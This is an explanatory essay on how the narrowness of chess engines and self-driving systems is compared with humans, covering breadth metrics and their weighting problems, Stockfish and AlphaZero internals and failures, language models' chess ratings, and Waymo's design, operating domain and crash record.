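# How Narrow Chess Engines and Self-Driving Cars Are Compared with Humans, and How Narrowness Can Be Measured

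## The claim that chess engines and self-driving cars are narrow

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software that succeeds only in a small range of tasks and environments. Researchers contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would succeed across a wide range. The two standard examples of narrow AI are chess engines and self-driving systems. A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. A self-driving system consists of the sensors, software and controls that drive a vehicle without a human driver under stated conditions. A definition on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses the same two domains and adds that there are degrees between narrow and general.

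In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write that chess engines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". As examples, they note that a self-driving car cannot submit a valid move when a chessboard is held in front of its cameras, and that even the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

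Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that it is anthropocentric to insist that general intelligence requires success at the tasks and in the environments that humans favour, which are a tiny part of what an agent could face. Humans cannot sense electric fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all human plans fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They think that entering a self-driving car in a chess tournament and taking its loss as evidence that it lacks general intelligence risks being as unfair as a dolphin looking down on human swimmers.

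These two assertions are compatible, even though the first ranks humans above the machines and the second is that humans should not be the standard. One agent can be broader than another under many standards, even if none of those standards is the right one. Suppose ten people write ten different lists of tasks, and a human succeeds at more items than a chess engine on every list. The human is then broader than the engine whichever list we use, but it does not follow that general intelligence means doing well on any particular list.

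Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful about chatbots, which they call "arguably still considerably narrower than humans", depending on how one divides up environments, domains and tasks. They don't qualify their claim about chess engines and cars in this way, but they also don't name the metrics they have in mind. And they argue that every weighting of tasks is arbitrary, so two equally plausible scoring models can give very different results. If plausible models can differ that much in general, it has to be shown for each metric that they all rate engines and cars as narrower than humans.

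### Older definitions

The usage goes back at least two decades. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied "narrow AI" to systems that perform particular functions that used to require human intelligence. He stressed that these systems match or exceed human performance, and he expected engineers to broaden them gradually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that many machines and animals are already superhuman in narrow domains, such as bats at interpreting sonar, calculators at arithmetic and chess programs at chess. He contrasted these with machines that have enough general intelligence to substitute for humans in every domain.

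Both definitions use humans as the standard. Kurzweil's covers only functions that humans once performed, so it excludes any skill that no human ever had, however useful. Bostrom's also covers bats, so any agent could be narrow, but he still defines a general machine as one that can stand in for a human. Neither definition includes a rule for deciding which of two agents is narrower.

In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a different symptom of narrowness. When the context or specification of a narrow system changes a little, humans generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it to restore its performance, whereas people can adapt on their own. By this criterion, a system with many skills could still be narrow if an engineer had to add each one.

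### Four choices in every metric

A metric of narrowness is a rule that turns performance on many tasks into a ranking of systems from narrow to general. Whoever builds one has to choose which tasks count, what counts as success, how much weight each task gets and how to combine the results. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, supplies most of the notation. Let $M$ be the set of tasks, $\mu$ a single task and $\pi$ the system under test. $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the system's measured performance on the task. Results can vary from run to run, so he works with the expected value, $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$. He lists three common ways to combine the results, by the worst case, the best case and the average:

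$$\Phi_{min}(\pi,M)=\min_{\mu\in M}\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

$$\Phi_{max}(\pi,M)=\max_{\mu\in M}\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

$$\Phi(\pi,M,p)=\sum_{\mu\in M}p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

In the average, $p$ is a probability distribution over the tasks, and it does the weighting. All three formulas measure overall performance. A simple way to get at breadth is to set a success threshold $\theta$ and add up the weights of the tasks on which the system reaches it:

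$$B(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\,:\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]\geq\theta}p(\mu)$$

Some invented scores between 0 and 1 make the choices concrete.

| | Chess against a master | Driving across a city | Cooking a meal | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-driving system | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The comparison depends partly on which tasks are on the list. If the list contains only chess, the engine is perfect and the car is useless. If it contains only driving, the car does well and the engine is useless. With all four tasks weighted equally, the human averages 0.7, the engine 0.25 and the car 0.225. A task is a goal in a given environment, so driving in sunshine and driving in snow can count as two tasks, and a self-driving system's makers may have designed it for only one of them.

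The number of tasks each can do also depends on the pass mark. At a threshold of 0.5, the human can do three of the four tasks and each machine can do one. At 0.95, the engine can still do one and the human can do none. Real pass marks for these activities vary at least as much. "Playing chess" can mean making legal moves or beating a grandmaster, and a car that crosses a city with one call for human help passes by some standards and fails by others.

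The weights matter just as much. A chess federation and a transport ministry would weight the columns differently. If chess gets nine tenths of the weight and the other three tasks share the rest equally, the engine scores 0.9 and the human about 0.35. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey of proposed tests, identifies this problem in a scheme that rates machines by their results across many games and tasks. The scheme's designers left open which tasks to use and how broad, important and relevant each one is. Legg and Hutter count these among the most central problems in building any intelligence test.

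The ranking depends on how the results are combined. The best-case formula puts the engine first, because its 1.0 at chess beats the human's best score of 0.9. The worst-case formula puts the human first, with 0.3 against 0 for both machines, but adding a task that none of the three can do would reduce every score to 0. No finite entity can reach every goal in every environment, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, so the worst-case formula can't distinguish between entities on a wide enough list of tasks.

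Averages can also favour one task unintentionally because of the units used to score it. Hernández-Orallo warns that if one task has scores up to 1 and another has scores up to 10,000, the larger scale will dominate the sum. If chess were scored from 0 to 100 in the table above and the other columns stayed the same, the engine's plain average would be 25 and the human's would be 8.1.

One remedy is the mean win rate, which compares systems task by task and gives the share of comparisons each one wins. The human beats the engine on three of the four tasks, whatever the units. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that HELM, a suite of tests for language models, initially adopted this rule because its tests use different scales. The paper also ranks the arithmetic mean among the least robust rules, since large gains on relatively few tasks can be enough to change a leaderboard,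 whereas a high win rate requires gains across many tasks. A chess engine is the extreme case, with all its gains on one task, so it looks better under an average than under a win rate.

### Low capability, and the boundary of the system

A low average is a poor sign of narrowness. An agent that scores 0.25 on each of the four tasks has the same average as the chess engine but is specialised in none of them. More generally, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that most AI testing reports a mean over some distribution of tasks, which discards the information an evaluator would need to understand the system or predict its results on new cases.

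Capability is how well a system performs, or how difficult the tasks are that it can solve. Generality is how widely its success is spread across tasks. A chess engine is highly capable but has very little generality. A mouse may well be general but not very capable, since it finds food, hides from predators and learns its way around a building. Counting tasks above a threshold doesn't fully separate the two properties, either. With a pass mark of 0.5, the evenly weak agent passes no tasks, so it counts as narrower than the engine.

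How narrow a system is also depends on whether we count the training procedure or the trained program as the system. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, and Scientific American reported that it beat leading programs at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so although the training procedure covers all three games, the finished chess player covers only chess.

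Engineers are part of the procedure that produces a hand-written program. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet says that the early chess programmers had learned how to build a chess-playing AI, but that neither this knowledge nor the program could generalise beyond similar board games. In his view, a hand-written program only stores the result of an engineer's thinking, and the intelligence lies in the thinking. Hernández-Orallo similarly remarks that the research team behind IBM's Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. A human driver is both a finished driver and the learner who became one. Some of the human lead in breadth may come from that, if the metric gives the human credit for learning but tests the machine only in its finished form.

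The boundary of the system can also be widened. A car could carry a bot that plays chess with its passengers, and in a sense the car would then play chess. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, which gives this example, denies that the car would be any more general, because a collection of narrow intelligences never adds up to a general one and integration between abilities is what counts. A metric that only counts tasks would still rate the car as more general. Fixing the boundary before the test avoids the worst of this problem, since a chess program in the dashboard does not broaden the part of the car that drives.

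### What makes a metric plausible

"Almost any plausible metric" means little without a standard for which metrics are plausible. A plausible metric seems to need at least three properties: it applies to any kind of agent, it doesn't assume in advance which agent is narrower, and small changes in description don't reverse its result.

Legg and Hutter's list of desirable properties for an intelligence test, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), includes the first of these and part of the second. They want a test that applies to everything "from a fly to a machine learning algorithm", with no bias towards any culture or species. IQ tests are not this general. Legg and Hutter point out that these tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of specialised algorithms for common IQ questions. This is true of humans and even of apes, but a machine could be exactly such a collection, get a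 respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. A test's interface can also exclude an agent. A chess engine takes positions in a fixed notation and a car takes signals from its sensors, so both would score zero on a written exam, however broad their abilities were.

A metric's result is fixed in advance if its list of tasks allows only one winner. A list of things that humans do well guarantees that humans will win, and a list of chess variants guarantees that the engine will. Removing tasks from the list afterwards has the same effect. Mastery of chess once looked like a pinnacle of human intellect, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following Bostrom, note that people stopped treating it as sufficient once machines had achieved it. If a task is removed whenever a machine learns to do it, machines will always count as narrow. A metric may still rank humans first, as long as a different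 result was possible.

The table of invented scores fails the stability condition. Suppose the tester replaces "chess" with four tasks: bullet, blitz, rapid and classical chess, which differ only in how much time players have. If each agent scores the same on all four as it did on chess, the engine now averages 4/7, or about 0.57, and the human 3.7/7, or about 0.53. The engine has overtaken the human even though neither agent has changed.

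David Balduzzi and colleagues address this problem in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They argue that redundant copies of tasks or agents should not affect an evaluation, and they propose a method called Nash averaging. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent to get a high score and the other picks a task to get a low one. The method takes its weights from the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching, and copies of a task share the weight that the original would have had alone. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), one advantage is that testers can include all their data without curating it first.

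For the table above, this game puts 8/15 of the weight on chess, splits the other 7/15 between driving and conversation, and ignores cooking. The engine scores 8/15. The human scores 0.3 × 8/15 + 0.8 × 7/15, which is also 8/15. The extra versions of chess no longer affect the scores, but the specialist now scores the same as the generalist. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Marc Lanctot and colleagues object that the method may assess agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that full immunity to copies leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important. Both objections fit this case well. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves concede that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

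There may be no perfect fix. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) surveys work that treats tasks as voters and systems as candidates. In that work, Zhang and Hardt (2024) use Arrow's theorem, a classic result on the limits of voting rules, to highlight a trade-off between the diversity of a set of tasks and the stability of the ranking. The trade-off is relevant here because chess and driving are very different tasks.

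For the comparison with humans, though, the ranking doesn't have to be fully immune to redescription. It only has to survive modest redescription, and a long list helps a great deal with that. With the same invented scores for chess and driving, if the human averages 0.8 over a hundred other tasks and the machine scores zero on all of them, the engine would need 115 versions of chess on the list to overtake the human on the plain average. The car would need 801 versions of driving, because its lead over the human at driving is only 0.1.

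## What a chess engine can and cannot do

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have been developing since 2008. The current version, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). The Stockfish developers report that it consistently wins engine championships, so it is about as strong as chess engines get.

### One move from start to finish

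Stockfish relies on a separate program to draw the board and move the pieces. The two programs exchange lines of plain text using the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol that Rudolf Huber and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen designed. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* includes a sample exchange. The display program sends "position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5", which sets up the starting position and advances one pawn for each side. It then sends "go" to start the search. The engine sends back numbers about its progress and finally "bestmove g1f3", which moves a knight from g1 to f3. The engine must end every "go" search with one "bestmove".

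The display program can also send any position as a line of Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the pieces row by row. The row "kpP5", for example, means a black king, a black pawn, a white pawn and five empty squares. A few more characters give the side to move, the remaining castling rights and some counters.

Stockfish then generates the legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each of them, the replies to those, and so on. The result is a tree of possible continuations. The value of a position for the player whose turn it is comes from the best move available:

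$$V(s)=\max_{a}\bigl[-V(s_a)\bigr]$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for one player is bad for the other.

This tree grows very quickly. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means scoring $35^4$, or about 1.5 million, final positions. Stockfish avoids most of this work with alpha-beta search. Suppose it has found that move A leaves White at least 0.3 pawns ahead, and the first reply it examines to move B leaves White a full pawn behind. Black's other replies cannot make B better for White, so the engine drops B without examining them. If it always examined the best moves first, it would need to score only 2,449 of the 1.5 million positions. This pruning never changes the answer. Stockfish also uses riskier shortcuts, which occasionally discard a good move.

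The engine scores the positions at the ends of the branches. Programmers used to write the scoring rules by hand, but the Stockfish developers removed the last hand-written rules in version 16.1, and a small neural network now does all the scoring. A move changes only a few squares, so the network can reuse most of its calculations from the previous position. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, which describes an early version, puts the speed at about 50 million positions per second, down from 100 million with the hand-written rules. The developers trained the current network on hundreds of billions of positions, with scores from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods. The engine passes the scores back up the tree and chooses the move with the highest value.

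### What the input and output leave out

A FEN line records where the pieces stand on the 64 squares, and it recognises twelve kinds of piece, six for each colour. It can't represent a photograph of a board or a question about why a move is good. It also leaves out the game's earlier positions, which matter because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. UCI therefore lets the display program send the earlier moves as well.

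The instructions an engine accepts are almost as limited. Through UCI, a user can restrict the search to certain moves or ask for a checkmate within a given number of moves. A programmer can add options, such as a riskier playing style. But a parent who wants the engine to lose narrowly to a child can't ask for that unless someone has written an option for it.

The format also allows impossible positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Stockfish scored a position with a white pawn on g1, where no white pawn can ever stand, as 5.11 pawns in White's favour. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the engine expects correct input and that UCI has no established way to report such errors. Version 19 checks positions more strictly. If a position fails, the engine prints an error message and shuts down.

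A narrow interface doesn't prove that a system is narrow. If we could reach a human grandmaster only through UCI commands, she would return one move per request, and we might conclude that she was a slow and rather weak chess engine, even though she still had all her other abilities. Stockfish's move generator, search and network work only on chess positions, so adding a camera and a loudspeaker wouldn't make it broader. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly write that programs like Deep Blue lack the data and architecture to succeed in other domains.

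### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Other famous engines work differently inside, but they do the same job.

| | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaZero (2017) | Stockfish 19 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Hand-written rules | Large network trained by self-play | Small network trained on scores from Leela |
| Search | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha-beta |
| Hardware | Hundreds of special chess chips | Special chips for neural networks | Ordinary processors |
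| Input | Chess position | Chess position | Chess position |
| Output | Move | Move | Move |

IBM's engineers built Deep Blue for chess down to the hardware, and it won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and no human games or advice. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe how it works. Its network takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs:

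$$(p,v)=f_\theta(s)$$

The first, $p$, is a probability for each move. The second, $v$, is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then runs many simulations, each of which follows one path down the tree. At every position along the path it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the move's average result so far, and $P$ is the probability the network initially gave the move. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which the search tried this move, and $C(s)$ is a factor that grows slowly.

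Suppose a position has 100 visits and $C$ is 1. Move A has an average result of 0.30, a probability of 0.60 and 59 visits, so it scores 0.40. Move B has an average of 0.10, a probability of 0.20 and 3 visits, so it scores 0.60 and gets the next simulation. An untried move with a probability of 0.01 scores 0.10. If A's average stays at 0.30, the search won't try that move until the position has had more than 900 simulations. Zahavy and colleagues allowed 400 per move in their matches. A brilliant move can therefore go unexamined if the network gives it a very low probability.

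AlphaZero's strength depends heavily on search. Zahavy and colleagues estimate that it is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it plays directly from the network's move probabilities, without search.

### Strength against human players

Elo ratings measure playing strength through results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is

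$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player of his era, peaked at 2882 in 2014 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3653 in March 2026 on CCRL, a rating list for engines. Two stronger versions have come out since version 17. If we simply subtract the ratings, the gap is 771 points, and Carlsen at his peak would score about 1% against Stockfish 17.1.

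We can't simply subtract the ratings, because they come from separate pools of players. Elo predicts results only from rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine on an engine-only list would not change any of the list's predictions. We can therefore infer very little from the 771-point difference about how an actual match would go.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that rated engines and people on the same scale. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, needed opponents of known strength, so they estimated ratings for severely restricted versions of Stockfish on the scale of the chess website Lichess. Stockfish rated 2597 when limited to 1,000 positions per move and 2838 when limited to 3,000. The median grandmaster rates 2730 in blitz, a fast form of chess. Even at a million positions per second, searching 3,000 positions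 takes three thousandths of a second. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports the same researchers' rating of 2987 for a Leela network. These ratings are estimates, but they leave a wide margin for error, because a normal Stockfish search covers thousands of times as many positions.

Chess engines still aren't perfect. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which means an expected score of about 56%. It also won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A pair is normally two games from the same opening with colours reversed, and a perfect player would never lose one. Each version lost some, so both must make mistakes.

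### Fortresses and Penrose positions

Some of the remaining mistakes are easy for people to see. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the opponent can't break through, even with a large advantage. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a well-known example. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, which is 29 points more material by the usual count. But the pawns wall in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops are confined to dark squares. White can draw by moving the king back and forth between light squares.

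A person can see that nothing will ever change. An engine that searches ten or twenty moves ahead finds Black still far ahead in material at the end of every line. The game is a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, which can be far beyond the end of the engine's search.

Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on two sets of difficult positions. It had to estimate the correct result for each of the 53 positions in the Penrose set and find every move of the solution to each puzzle in the Challenge set. They used a quickly trained version, considerably weaker than the full AlphaZero, but gave it a million simulations per position. They then trained other versions that could start some of their practice games from the puzzle positions, but did not give them the solutions.

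| Training | Penrose set solved | Challenge set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.64% | 11.76% |
| Self-play that also starts from the puzzles | 96.23% | 76.47% |
| The same, with all the added exploration aids | 100% | 94.11% |

The first Penrose result is much worse than guessing. The set includes 29 positions based on two Penrose puzzles, and 23 of these are draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would have got most of them right. AlphaZero's errors were systematic. On the original Penrose position, the network's estimate changed from a win for White to a loss after the search.

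Training on some positions helped AlphaZero solve closely related ones, but it did not give AlphaZero a general idea of a blocked position that it could apply to a new one. When the researchers trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions from the Penrose set, it solved 15 of the other 17 (88.24%). When they instead held back the original Penrose position and all its variations and trained it on the rest, it solved two of the 17 test positions (11.76%). Fifteen of those 17 positions were draws.

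Other engines have similar trouble. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson added and removed pieces in known fortresses and tested Leela on the resulting positions. Even after a million simulations, the best Leela network did not solve them all. In many cases the search had not explored the right move enough, and in others it found the move but evaluated the position incorrectly. Zahavy's team also tried their positions on a web version of Stockfish that ran well below full strength. It evaluated the Penrose position as a draw with only one black bishop, but not with two. It evaluated another position as winning for Black when White could force checkmate in five moves.

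Human players have exploited these weaknesses in real games. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by blocking the position and offering sacrifices until the engine pressed too hard. Such wins have become rarer as engines have improved. Programmers can also fix particular weaknesses. Crystal, an engine based on Stockfish, includes code for detecting fortresses.

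*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for scores that contradict each other. For instance, if we mirror a position and swap the colours, the player to move should have the same chances as before. The researchers found violations of such rules in both Leela and Stockfish. They had adjusted Stockfish's search to match Leela's strength over at least 1,000 games, but they warn that Stockfish's contradictions look larger because the two engines use different scoring scales.

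These failures look like narrowness within chess rather than ordinary errors, at least in the trained player. I would expect ordinary errors to be scattered over many kinds of position, but AlphaZero's failures cluster in a few kinds and mostly disappear after practice on those kinds. The training procedure can evidently produce a player that handles these positions.

These failures matter much less for the comparison with humans. Chess players composed and collected these positions specifically to trick computers, so the human advantage on them is partly due to how they were chosen. If we weight positions by how often they come up in games, the failures hardly count. An engine that played perfect chess, including in fortresses, would still only play chess. The official version of Stockfish plays only standard chess and variants with a shuffled back row.

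### Language models at the chessboard

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can play chess without a built-in chess program because their training text includes a lot of chess. Unlike chess engines, they have no move generator, so nothing stops them from writing an illegal move.

chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a hobby project that tracks how well they play, with results for models released as recently as November 2026. Each model receives the position and the move history as text and has to reply with one move. After an illegal move it gets a second chance, and a second illegal move loses the game. The words in brackets below show how much reasoning the model did.

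| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
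| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

Small error rates add up over a chess game, which can easily last 40 moves. If errors are independent, GPT-6 Astra, whose legal-move rate is 99.5%, will attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games, and Claude Fable 5.2 will in about 52%. Older models were much worse. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would make two illegal attempts in a row, and so lose, in about half of its 40-move games. This is probably much of the reason it rates below a program that picks legal moves at random.

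Part of the problem is notation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts an answer as an illegal move if it breaks the rules of chess or isn't written in valid chess notation. The rate of answers with invalid notation was 14.4% for Claude Opus and under 1% for each of the other models, including GPT-3.5 at 0.20%. The test therefore measures some formatting ability as well as chess.

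Language models have improved quickly at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random, and only the strongest could beat it reliably. In that test, OpenAI's o3 model had a rating of 758 at a low reasoning setting. The rating scales differ, so we can't calculate the exact improvement, but the best models now play like strong club players.

Language models are still far behind chess engines. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, each language model played 32 games against engines. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 2071. Sol was about level with Stockfish limited to 100 positions per move, which had a rating of 2085. Against Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions per move, Gemini would be expected to score about 2.5%.

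These ratings depend on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same rating in the Princeton experiment and at chessbenchllm, where it was rated 2178, but Sol's rating was 484 points lower at chessbenchllm. The two tests used different prompts, opponents and types of Lichess rating, and neither had many games. The gap between these models and a full-strength engine is much larger than this uncertainty.

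Bhaskar and colleagues also combined the two kinds of system in a model called Queen, which connects a Leela network to a small language model so that it can choose a move and explain it in English. Queen's rating was 2697, close to the median grandmaster but 290 points below the Leela network alone. Its explanations were fluent, but GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61.

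Novaknown reports that the language model rates only 514 without the Leela chess network. The researchers measured this on an early version of Queen, which rated 1782 with the network. The version without it received a written list of the pieces instead and lost all 32 of its games. Most of the early version's chess ability evidently depended on Leela.

The same study shows that a system can be stronger at chess than another but able to do fewer things. GPT-5.6 Sol played chess, wrote explanations of thousands of positions for Queen's training and graded the finished prose, while Stockfish played chess and scored positions. If the pass mark for chess is beating a median grandmaster, Stockfish passes and Sol fails, but Sol can still write explanations and grade prose. If the pass mark is finishing a game legally, Sol usually passes too, but a program that picks legal moves at random always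 passes despite having no skill. The 44 points that Stockfish gained in September made it stronger at chess without increasing the number of things it can do.

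## What a self-driving system can and cannot do

A chess engine receives a complete description of the board in a line of text, but a self-driving system has to build its own description of the road from sensor readings many times a second and act on it before the situation changes. The main example here is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo provides more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

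### From sensors to steering

Waymo's cars carry three main kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings in three dimensions by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Cameras detect street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures how fast things are moving and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. The software also has a detailed map of the area. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the map to memory, because it lets the onboard computer use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

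The next step is perception, which turns the readings into a description of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which two networks do this side by side. The fast one combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time into a list of objects and their properties. The slow one is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on Waymo's own driving data to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast network finds room to pass, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

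A third network uses both descriptions to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories. A trajectory is a list of the positions the car will occupy over the next few seconds. In the textbook version of planning, the software picks the trajectory $\tau$ with the lowest expected cost:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_{y}P(y\mid\tau)\,C(\tau,y)$$

Here $y$ is something the other road users might do, $P(y\mid\tau)$ is its probability if the car follows $\tau$, and $C$ is the penalty for the outcome. The probability depends on $\tau$ because other people react to the car. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Slowing down carries a penalty of 5 points for lost time, whatever the pedestrian does. Keeping the same speed carries no penalty if he stays where he is and a penalty of 1,000 points if he steps out. The car should slow down if the chance that he steps out is above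 0.5%.

Waymo's planner is a trained network and doesn't compute this sum explicitly. Waymo trains it in a simulator, using rewards and penalties for its driving. A separate program checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws before the real car follows it, and can block it. Control software then turns the approved trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

A single left turn can require the system to read a traffic light, estimate the speed of oncoming cars, detect a cyclist, predict whether a pedestrian will cross and obey a police officer who overrules the light. If each of these counted as a separate task, a self-driving system could pass dozens of tasks where a chess engine passes one. But the output of all this work is steering, acceleration, braking and signals.

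A self-driving system is narrow because its outputs all serve one kind of goal, getting a vehicle from one place to another safely, legally and comfortably. The small number of outputs isn't what makes it narrow, since everything a person does ends in muscle movements, and a person can use them to cook, write or play the violin.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard scale for driving automation.

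| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions and brings itself to a safe stop if it has to | Nothing |
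| 5 | Drives wherever a typical human driver could | Nothing |

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" requires constant human supervision despite its name, which puts it at Level 2.

These levels mostly describe how the system and the human divide the work, rather than how general the system is. A shuttle that runs without a driver on one mile of private road is at Level 4, while a driver-assistance system that works on every motorway in a country is at Level 2. Only Level 5 requires breadth, and it defines that breadth by the conditions human drivers can handle. A system that could also drive on roads too icy for any person would not be rated higher.

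The stated conditions at Levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations define an ODD as the domain in which the designers intend the system to operate properly, including limits on place, road type, speed and weather. Companies have to file it with the state, so anyone can read where the designers think the system's competence ends. Waymo's current California filing is its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026).

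| Dimension | Waymo's approved domain in California |
|---|---|
| Place | Mapped areas of Northern and Southern California |
| Road type | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation in widespread snow or ice |
| Time | Day and night |
| Other limits | Waymo can restrict place, time, road features or weather further whenever it chooses |

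If the car meets conditions outside its limits, the system is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling over and stopping.

The choice of weights is unusually easy to see when a system's operating domain is published. Two road types (city streets and freeways), four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and widespread snow) and two times of day make 16 environments, and the approved domain covers 12 of them. In November 2026 Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips, which left six environments. If each environment has equal weight, the share in which the service ran fell from 75% to 37.5% within days.

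Weighting by rides would give a much smaller fall, because most of the service never used freeways. Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). An ordinary human driver can manage all 16 environments, though less well in snow, and so counts as broader under either weighting.

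The domain is only a rough guide to what the system can do. It may exclude a city where the car is able to drive, because the owner has no permit there. It can also include roads where the car is unsafe. Freeways were still in Waymo's approved domain when California decided that the company's cars were too dangerous to drive on them.

### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

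The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. These figures are for crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The count ignores fault, so the second row includes cases in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

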